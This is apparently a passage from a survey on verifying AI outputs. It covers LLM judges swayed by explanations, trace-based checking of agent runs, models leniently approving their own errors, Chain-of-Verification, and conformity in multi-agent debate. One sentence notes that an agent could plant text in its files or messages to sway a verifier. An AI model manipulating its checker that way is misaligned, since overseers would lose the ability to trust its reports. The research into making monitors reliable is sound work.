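Explanations can still mislead more recent judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge answers involving images. A plausible explanation lowered their average rate of rejecting wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation.

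These results support Feng and colleagues' idea that reasoning can act as misleading support, though the readers tested had not written the reasoning themselves. They also suggest that hiding the reasoning puts the strongest verifiers at a disadvantage, because they can find errors in it. A proof verifier still has to read the argument, because the argument is the finished work, but it does not see the private reasoning that led the generator to it.

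### Arguments and records

When an agent uses tools, the finished work may leave out the evidence that a verifier needs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to add up a user's February spending and update a savings report. The saved report gave $1,147 for purchases at Amazon, but the account data the agent had retrieved added up to $1,832.48. The reported number looks plausible on its own, so a verifier can find the mistake only by reading the trace, the record of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

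Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs of a personal assistant and paired each faulty run with a clean one, making 637 pairs. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf inspects the files and data the agent leaves behind, Autorubric reads the agent's final response, and Sauron is their own system.

| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf without the trace | 52% | 43% |
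| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric without the trace | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron, which searches the trace and the final state | 97% | 2% |

Without the trace, Gandalf flagged faulty runs only slightly more often than clean ones, and Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. The test makes the trace look unusually important, because many of the planted faults were visible only there. On 100 ordinary runs, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.92 without the trace, and Sauron reached 0.96 with it. But on a mixed set, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when Sanayei and colleagues removed the trace.

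This is consistent with the case for hiding the generator's reasoning, because the withheld material is different. A chain of thought consists of the model's arguments for its conclusion, and the same flaw can shape the arguments and the conclusion. A bank's reply to a query is a record. The agent chose the query but didn't write the reply, so the reply can contradict the agent's account. Hiding the arguments makes the verifier judge for itself, which it often can't do without the records.

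This difference is hard to see in mathematics because a complete proof contains nearly everything a verifier needs. The main exceptions are cited theorems, which QED's verifier looks up, and the results of computations. A spending report does not contain the bank's replies, so a verifier that sees only the report has to trust it.

A trace mixes records with arguments because it also contains the agent's own messages. Sauron therefore splits the checking. One part searches the trace and the final state and proposes specific claims, such as "the lookup returned $1,832.48". If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call reads only the claim and the passage it cites, not the reasoning that led to the claim. Switching off this separate check lowered F1 by 0.03, so isolation helped, though far less than access to the trace. An agent could still mislead the system by writing text into its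 files or messages to sway a verifier.

### How a model can check its own work

Access to records also helps explain why a verifier can be useful when it runs on the same model as the generator. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VeriHarness*, using reports, spreadsheets and other office work. They point out that the verifier can compare several attempts and look where they disagree. It can spend its whole context on a few claims instead of the entire task. It can also open a source file to settle a doubt that never arose during the original work, and follow written instructions based on earlier failures.

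In one example, three attempts report a company's revenue for 2025. Two cite a draft and give 100 million dollars, and the third cites the final report and gives 120 million dollars. A vote would choose 100 million. One verifier context examines the disagreement and finds that the final report replaced the draft. Another context checks what all three attempts agree on and finds that the currency should be euros. A third context combines the findings and corrects the answer.

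Both kinds of check are necessary, because agreement between attempts was poor evidence that an answer was right in these tasks. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at banking, legal and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one value was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

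Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness raised the average score from 47.2 for a single attempt to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. A simpler verifier with the same tools, which could also revise the work, reached 50.7 and 53.1. Putting the two investigations into one context lowered the average by 0.8 points with either model, while removing the written instructions lowered it by more than two. So most of the gain came from evidence and from knowing what to check. The experiment does not measure the value of working outside the generator's context, because every version of the verifier did so.

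Errors shared by all the attempts remained the hardest to remove. When the system only selected the best of ten attempts, it scored 6.1 points above their average on tasks where they disagreed, but only 0.6 points above it where they all gave the same answer. The context that tested shared claims never rejected a value that all ten attempts had right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an earlier, correct result rather than the later step that contained the error.

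Zhang and colleagues also let the model write its own instructions after it saw which errors it had missed on practice tasks. In separate runs on two benchmarks, the model wrote the same rule, that a recalculation that matches the other attempts does not count as confirmation.

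## Hiding the proposed answer from the checker

A proposed answer can sway a verifier even when the verifier works in a fresh context and does not see the reasoning behind the answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 255 medical image questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal, a small open model, had approved a proposed answer. They then proposed a different answer to each question, and the model approved that one too in 187 cases (73%). In 68 of the pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and the model approved both answers in 63 of these.

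A stricter separation hides the proposed answer from the checker. The checker receives only the question, or a smaller question about one of the facts in the answer. The software or another model call then compares the checker's reply with the proposed answer. For the dates in 1900, the checker would work out the number of days itself instead of judging whether 60 is correct.

### Chain-of-Verification

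An early version of this idea dates from 2023. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model check its own factual statements in four steps, without a search engine:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
3. It answers these questions.
4. It reads the draft, the questions and the replies, and writes a corrected answer.

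In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers "Chicago", and the corrected list leaves her out.

The versions of the method differ in what the model may read in step 3. In the joint version, it writes the questions and replies in one go, with the draft in its context. The two-step version puts all the questions into a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor the other questions. A further version adds a prompt that explicitly compares each reply with the draft, which requires reading both. With Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, the share of correct items was:

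| Version | Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but separating the questions made no consistent difference. On biographies, the explicit comparison helped more than hiding the draft. The checks also removed some correct items. On the lists of people, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

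The method worked because Llama could often answer separate questions correctly about facts it had got wrong in its lists. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which contain the claim and make the model more likely to agree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits the improvement. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) cites their targeted questions and describes an agent system that gives its checkers single claims in separate contexts. According to the paper, independence alone is not enough, so the checkers also look for counterexamples and other kinds of sources.

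### How often models approve their own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues studied questions to which the model often does not know the correct answer. They tested six open vision-language models, which read both images and text, on five datasets of questions about medical images. The models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then judged its own answer in a fresh context containing the image, the question and the answer.

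The verifiers gave the wrong verdict 48.5% of the time and accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. This false acceptance rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, verifiers accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

The models were also more lenient towards their own mistakes, a tendency that Jin and colleagues call own-error dependence. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one without being told which model had written it. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance (the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a verifier's own errors as for other models' errors. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would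 therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Part of this may come from the questions rather than from who wrote the answer. A model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer, where a mistake is easier to spot. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier studies of self-preference. To correct for this, it replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Jin and colleagues' statistical model includes a term for each pairing of question and verifier, which should remove some of this effect.

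They also tested whether models prefer their own answers, right or wrong. Verifiers favoured their own right answers, but on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. With Gemma it was 26 points stronger for wrong answers, while with Phi-4 it was 7 points weaker.

False acceptance does more damage when a system uses the verdict as feedback. In a five-turn correction loop, a verifier judged the current answer in a fresh context, and the generator received the verdict and explanation before answering again. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Fresh contexts did not stop errors from persisting because the old answer and its approval passed from one context to the next. The prompt for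 the next attempt also asked for "a corrected answer" regardless of the verdict, which may have led models to abandon some correct answers.

### Why solving the question again repeats the error

Jin and colleagues tested whether the verifiers accepted wrong answers because they ignored the image. They replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, and the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers they had accepted before. The image therefore influenced some verdicts but did little to help the verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones.

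Another possible cause was the influence of the proposed answer, so the model solved the question again without seeing it. In 79.0% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, it repeated the error 75.7% of the time and reached the right answer 8.3% of the time. Verifying answers by re-solving and comparing accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which was worse than letting the verifier see the answer.

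The errors return because solving the question without seeing the answer is simply another independent attempt by the same model.

Suppose one model usually applies the leap-year shortcut to 1900 and another usually applies the full rule. Each model's answer counts as approved if a second, isolated run gives the same answer. With invented rates, the results are:

| Answer | Shortcut model: all answers | Shortcut model: approved answers | Full-rule model: all answers | Full-rule model: approved answers |
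|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (right) | 27% | 13% | 90% | 99% |
| 60 (false leap year) | 70% | 87% | 7% | under 1% |
| 58 (addition slip) | 3% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |

The check nearly eliminates the addition slip in both cases, because a second run seldom makes the same slip. But it makes the shortcut model's output worse, since two runs are far more likely to agree on 60 than on 59. Isolation cannot remove the leap-year error, because every run makes it.

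Larger models may not escape this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied factual errors that a model repeated in its most likely answer and in all 15 further samples. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A different model may therefore expose many of these errors, although different models' errors are correlated. The 9.6% understates the overlap because it leaves out errors that the second model makes only some of the time.

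### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to use a second answer as a guide to what the checker should look for, instead of as a vote. It rechecks only answers that the verifier has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which produces a rival answer. Three stages follow, all using the same model in fresh contexts:

| Stage | What it may read | What stays hidden | What it produces |
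|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The accepted answer and the rival | The image | A neutral question about the image that separates the two answers |
| Measure | The image and the neutral question | Both answers | A written observation |
| Bind | The observation and both answers, in random order | The image, and which answer the verifier had accepted | The answer that the observation supports |

The acceptance stands only if Bind chooses the accepted answer.

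In an invented example, the question is which lung contains a white patch on a chest X-ray. The image usually shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's right lung appears on the left. A letter L marks the patient's left side. A model that detects the patch on the left of the image may answer "left lung", and the verifier may accept this. If the rival answer is "right lung", Contrast can generate the question of whether the patch is on the side marked L. Measure inspects the image and returns the observation that the patch is on the opposite side. Bind matches this observation to "right lung", and MirageCheck revokes the acceptance.

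If the second answer is also "left lung", there is no disagreement to build a test from. The method also needs a source outside the model to check. For the dates in 1900, Contrast could output the question "How many days did February have in 1900?" Measure could get the answer, 28, from a calendar. Without one, it would have to rely on the same model's memory and might again return 29.

According to the paper's summary, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The per-model results match this figure, averaging 59.4% for the competing method and 44.8% for MirageCheck. But the per-dataset results average 58.9% and 39.5%, a difference of 19.4 points, even though they cover the same 30 combinations. In both sets of results, MirageCheck still accepted about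 40% or more of the wrong answers.

It also revoked the acceptance of many right answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, the rates were:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary verifier, overruled if one new answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

If 41% of the answers were correct to begin with, which was the average in the correction loop, these rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 45% to 54%. An earlier trial of the same idea, across all 30 combinations, revoked 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

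MirageCheck revoked far more acceptances than a single new answer did, so its rival answers probably did not all come from simply asking the question once more. The full procedure made about nine model requests per answer on two of the datasets.

In the correction loop, MirageCheck prevented harm but hardly improved the answers. Average accuracy was 41.2% at the start and 41.3% after five turns. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false acceptance fell from 87.7% with the ordinary verifier to 42.7% with MirageCheck.

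To measure how much hiding the answers contributed, Jin and colleagues revealed the hidden information on a sample from another dataset. Giving Measure both answers raised false acceptance from 52.8% to 55.8%. Showing Bind which answer the verifier had accepted raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Removing a whole stage on the same sample raised it much more, to 72.4% without Contrast and 68.8% without Measure. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking a specific question about the image and using the reply, while hiding the answers added a few points at most.

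### Text and stronger models

The acceptance rates in these experiments are weak evidence about stronger models, because the six models were poor at the task. In one test, five of them judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right, or upper or lower, half of an image. Even when the prompt contained the coordinate that settled the question, they were correct in only 57% of attempts. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was also 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

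Models also tend to accept their own errors when checking text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Accuracy improved least when a model checked its own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own wrong answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models, when wrong, were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer to a correct one. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

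Stronger models can still check their own work usefully in mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), experts graded 1,860 steps from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for difficult problems. On most problems, each model judged its own steps correctly more often than it had written them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

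Questions that depend on recalled facts are harder to check than mathematics or logic because, as Lu and colleagues explain, checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small models estimate whether their own answers were right. For Qwen2.5-7B, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.89 on school science questions, but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

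None of these studies hid the proposed answer, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a close alternative on school mathematics. The judge could see the proposed answer but had to commit to its own before using it. Qwen3 models answered the problems without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy near 20%. The judge accepted 1.2% of their wrong answers under this rule, compared with 71.9% when it recalculated with the proposed answer in view and did not have to commit first.

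Zhou also derives a limit on false acceptance. A judge that reaches its answer independently, and accepts only an exact match, can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

false acceptance ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. In this experiment a was about 93%, so the limit was 7%. In the medical experiments, solving again succeeded on only 8.3% of such questions, which puts the limit at about 92% and leaves almost no protection.

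A judge's own mistakes can also make it reject correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on short factual answers without giving it a source. The judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, but 54% when also given the question. With the question, the judge probably generated its own answer and used that as the reference.

With a stronger judge, committing first helped on one programming task and did harm on another. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 score them. The system repeatedly kept the best-scoring programs and asked for new ones based on them. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored highly but failed a hidden test:

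| Task | Judge reads the program and scores it | Judge first writes its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed text, so programs with the same fault matched it. The study covers only four tasks, two of which showed no problem with either method. The perfect result on intervals may also be partly luck, because Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three separate attempts.

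Gozel recommends first testing whether a judge can solve the tasks it will check. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. When it judged programs just by reading them, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96.

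## Debate between parts that read each other's answers

In debate, each agent in a group solves a problem alone before comparing its answer with the others', much like a judge that solves a problem before reading a proposed answer. The group repeats the comparison over several rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to make language models' answers more factual and better reasoned.

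### How a debate proceeds

The usual procedure, as Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe it in *Debate or Vote*, has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The software gives each agent the question again, along with the latest answers of the agents it may read, usually including its own.
3. All the agents write new answers at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the most common final answer wins.

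Suppose three agents count the days from 1 February to 1 April 1900 and answer 59, 59 and 60. In the next round, the third agent may read that century years are usually not leap years and correct itself. But the other two also read its claim that 1900 is divisible by four, and one or both may switch to 60. A vote on the first answers would have returned 59 without this risk.

Because a debate ends in a vote, a comparison with a single agent credits debate with gains that may come from voting alone. Choi and colleagues therefore compared the vote after a debate with a vote on the first answers. They ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense. In a full debate, every agent reads all the others. In a sparse debate, it reads only some of them, and in a centralized one, a central agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one. The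 average accuracy after two rounds of debate was:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Full debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralized debate | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Every form of debate did worse than the plain vote, and in five of the six cases, five rounds of debate did worse than two. But for Qwen, the vote's lead over full debate came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, full debate matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, full debate and the vote scored within half a point of each other on school mathematics.

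### Why the average belief does not change

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents only count answers. An agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Whenever it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Take an agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads one peer, which is right with probability 2/3. If the peer is right, the counts become 3 and 1 and the belief rises to 3/4. If the peer is wrong, the counts become 2 and 2 and the belief falls to 1/2. The average of the two outcomes is

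2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

The agent changes its belief either way, but its expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money over a series of fair bets.

The general case shows what the result depends on. Let S be the sum of the agent's counts and p its belief in the right answer. If it reads m peers that are right with average probability q, its expected new belief is

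(S·p + m·q) / (S + m).

This equals p exactly when q = p, meaning that the agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent. Copies of one model that all read each other meet this condition. If the peer in the example were right with probability 0.8, the agent's expected belief would rise from 0.667 to 0.7. But if the peer had the same total count, its expected belief would fall by the same amount after it read the weaker agent's answer, so the group's average would still not change.

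Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose three agents each start with counts of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. A vote on their first answers is right with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. All three then read all three answers, including their own, so their counts change in the same way. Each agent is still right two thirds of the time on average, but a vote on their second answers is right only 72.4% of the time, because the debate has correlated their errors and a vote corrects correlated errors less well.

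In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly level from round to round, as the model predicts. Arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B appears to be an exception, because reading peers' answers seems to have made the individual agents less accurate. A single agent was right 81% of the time and the first vote 99%, but after three rounds of full debate the vote was right only 67% of the time. When a vote among five agents is wrong, at most two of them are right, so their average accuracy after the debate could have been no higher than about 80%, and was probably well below that.

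Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which agents kept the right answer once they reached it, which no working system could do without already knowing the answer. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate from about 71% to 83%, so agents in ordinary debate often found the right answer, but some later gave it up. Two practical substitutes relied on the previous round's majority answer instead. Under one rule, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority's, and under the other, they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. With two rounds, both rules reached about 76%, slightly below the plain vote they approximate.

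### When debate can beat a vote

Hu and colleagues proposed a theory in 2025 in which agents consider the content of each other's messages, including the arguments, instead of only counting answers. As *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, each agent's response reflects an underlying idea about the problem. An agent that reads the others' responses infers which idea best explains them by multiplying the evidence from each.

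Suppose four agents answer 60 without explanation, and a fifth answers 59 and quotes the exception for century years. A reader initially considers the full leap-year rule and the shortcut equally likely. If each bare 60 is twice as likely under the shortcut as under the full rule, the four together make the odds 16 to 1 for the shortcut. If the explained answer is fifty times as likely under the full rule, the odds become 50 to 16 for the full rule. The reader therefore chooses 59, although 60 would win a majority vote.

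Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more likely than a vote to be right under certain conditions. At least one first answer must fit the true idea better than it fits any false one. Each response must also depend only on the underlying idea, so that responses count as separate pieces of evidence. Copies of one model violate the second condition when they share a mistake, and four copies of the same false belief then count as four independent observations. A detailed but wrong explanation can also get the weight that the theory gives to a good one, as happened when judges accepted wrong answers because of the reasoning attached to them.

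*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed two changes to make debate more useful. One is to vary the starting answers by sampling ten responses and selecting five that contain as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%.

The selection also discards information, because it reduces the lead of an answer that most of the ten samples gave. Zhu and colleagues' proof that the change helps assumes that more distinct starting answers never lower a debate's chance of success. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and improvement was very small, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, the varied start beat a plain vote on six of eight tests with Qwen and on five with Llama.

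The other change has each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that the other agents can give more weight to confident answers. In the example with counts of 2 and 1, suppose a right answer from the peer adds 2 to the first count and a wrong one adds 1 to the second. The new belief is 4/5 after a right answer and 1/2 after a wrong one, and the average rises from 0.667 to 0.70. If the peer is equally confident in both cases, so that either answer adds 2, the average stays at 0.667. Stating confidence helps only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

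Models do not meet this requirement well on their own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B agents stated an average confidence of 95% after debating hard science and logic questions, although they were right 60% of the time. The agents were only 1.4 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to reward agents for confidence that matched correctness and to teach them to use each other's confidence.

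With both changes, debate beat the plain vote on all eight tests for each model. The gain averaged about 2.5 points and ranged from 0.2 to 7.1. Some of the gain may come from the training rather than the debate, because the plain vote used the untrained models. A fairer test would also compare debate with a plain vote among the trained model's independent answers.

Yoa and colleagues' system starts a debate only when it is likely to help. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and the software checks the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. If these suggest low confidence, the leader reads a challenge from one other agent and then, if its confidence is still low, gets support from another. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of other multi-agent methods, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. But if the model assigns high probability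 to a wrong answer, such as that February 1900 had 29 days, the system would never start the debate that might correct it.

### Reading peers and revising alone

An agent that improves its answer after reading others' answers might have done so just by thinking again. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent sees only its own previous answer. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. One test set, MMLU-Hard, contained multiple-choice questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

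They also varied how many peers an agent read in each round. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, the results after the last round were:

| Peers read per round | Accuracy of the vote | Agents giving the most common answer | Questions with at least one right answer | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-correction) | 66.7% | 82% | 88% | 6,170 |
| 2 | 60.7% | 82% | 83% | 7,854 |
| 4 | 59.7% | 85% | 77% | 10,316 |
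| 9 | 60.7% | 90% | 74% | 17,401 |

When the agents read more of their peers' answers, they agreed more and dropped more of the correct answers that only some of them had held. The vote's accuracy hardly changed because most of these answers were already losing the vote, but they would still have been useful to a better method of combining answers.

Reading nine peers' answers barely changed the individual agents' accuracy. The agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones, but they had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. At an accuracy of 60%, these rates mean a loss of 7.7 percentage points and a gain of 7.6. Accuracy would therefore stay nearly constant, as it would in a martingale, although Bertalanič and Fortuna call the result a net benefit.

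Debate did worse than isolation mainly because voting helped less. Isolated agents were right 62.2% of the time on average, and their vote added 4.5 points. Debating agents were right 59.9% of the time, and their vote added only 0.8 points because, after debating, they tended to make the same mistakes.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity. They report that agents adopted the most common peer answer 77% of the time after reading two peers and 85.5% after reading nine. These figures probably overstate the effect, because on average 87% of the agents already gave the most common answer in the first round and could match the majority by keeping it. In a control where agents read reasoning about unrelated questions, the same measure was 25%, the rate expected by chance with four options. The loss of minority answers is better evidence of conformity.

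The results also depend on the settings. At a higher temperature, self-correction fell to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%, a difference that was not significant. Agents had to keep their reasoning to about four lines, and their peers received at most 140 tokens of it, which left little room for a convincing argument. A single Qwen agent with more space and an instruction to check its work also scored 66.7%, using only 619 tokens.

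Results for other models and questions were mixed, but debate was never clearly better. On GSM-Hard, which contains school problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen scored 58.8% with debate and 61.0% with self-correction. It scored highest, 63.2%, when agents read solutions to unrelated problems, perhaps because these contained useful arithmetic steps. Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% with debate and 48.3% with self-correction, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant difference on either test set. In a small trial on GSM-Hard, the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-32B also did worse with debate (58.6%) than with self-correction (63.0%). All of these models answer without the long chains of thought that current reasoning models produce.

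### Wrong majorities and correct minorities

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates to find out what goes wrong in longer discussions. The agents were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and some teams could use tools or look up documents. Language models labelled the errors in each debate, and people checked a sample of 200. For comparison, the study also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer.

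| Problem | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent misreading of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Agents in successful debates thus made about as many ordinary mistakes as those in failed debates, but they corrected more of them. Many of the failures to correct mistakes began in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. Hindsight may explain part of the difference in premature consensus, because early agreement looks premature mainly when the answer turns out to be wrong. A model that did not know the outcome labeled the successful debates, while the labels for failed debates started from summaries of what had gone wrong.

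Pitre and colleagues also tracked how the group's answer changed from the first round to the last. As shares of all debates:

| Questions | Wrong majority corrected | Right majority lost | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 12.8% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 24.9% | 4.8% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
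| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 16.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Ethics (moral judgments) | 3.3% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 28.8% |
| All | 20.7% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Correct minorities lost more than twice as often as they prevailed, and Pitre and colleagues conclude that debate tends to preserve the majority's answer. But a vote on the first answers would have rejected all of these minorities, while about 30% of them prevailed in debate. Debate does worse than a vote only when it loses a correct majority answer. Everywhere except in Ethics, it corrected more wrong majorities than it lost correct ones.

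This looks much better than a martingale, but the improvement may not come from agents reading each other's answers. Some agents could search for evidence, and the study did not compare debate with agents that revised alone. On MedQA, the majority was right in 7% of debates at the start and 63% at the end, which suggests that something besides persuasion contributed. On the two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, giving teams a search tool reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. Often no calculation or document can settle a moral disagreement, which may be why a correct minority rarely won on moral questions.

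Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a minority that had the correct answer. Giving agents different roles had no detectable effect either.

A system can try to intervene before the agents settle on an answer. Pitre and colleagues trained a small program to predict premature consensus one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and confidence, without reading their messages. It caught 69% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. They did not test whether acting on the warnings improves the final answers.

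### Topology and the spread of errors

A topology determines how many messages the agents read and how many steps a message needs to reach the most distant agent. With ten agents, the common topologies compare as follows:

| Topology | Who reads whom | Messages read per round | Most steps a message needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 9 | 9 |
| Star | A central agent reads all the others, and they read it | 18 | 2 |
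| Tree | Each agent reads up to two agents below it | 9 | 3, to reach the top |
| Ring, a sparse graph | Each agent reads two neighbours | 20 | 5 |
| Full graph | Every agent reads all the others | 90 | 1 |

An error can use the same links as a correction. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, treat a false claim like an infection. If each agent that repeats the claim convinces more than one other agent on average, the claim tends to spread, and otherwise it tends to die out. In a network where every agent has k neighbours, this average is

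R = q · τ · k,

where τ measures how much exposure one link carries and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim.

One experiment used six agents, all copies of grok-4.3, on 36 fictional problems with two possible answers each. One agent started with a false claim. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, that agent convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of its neighbours. The adoption rate was one in three each time, so extra links exposed more agents to the claim without making it more convincing. On 12 problems where the exchange continued, the false claim spread to 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and to 33% when each had four or five.

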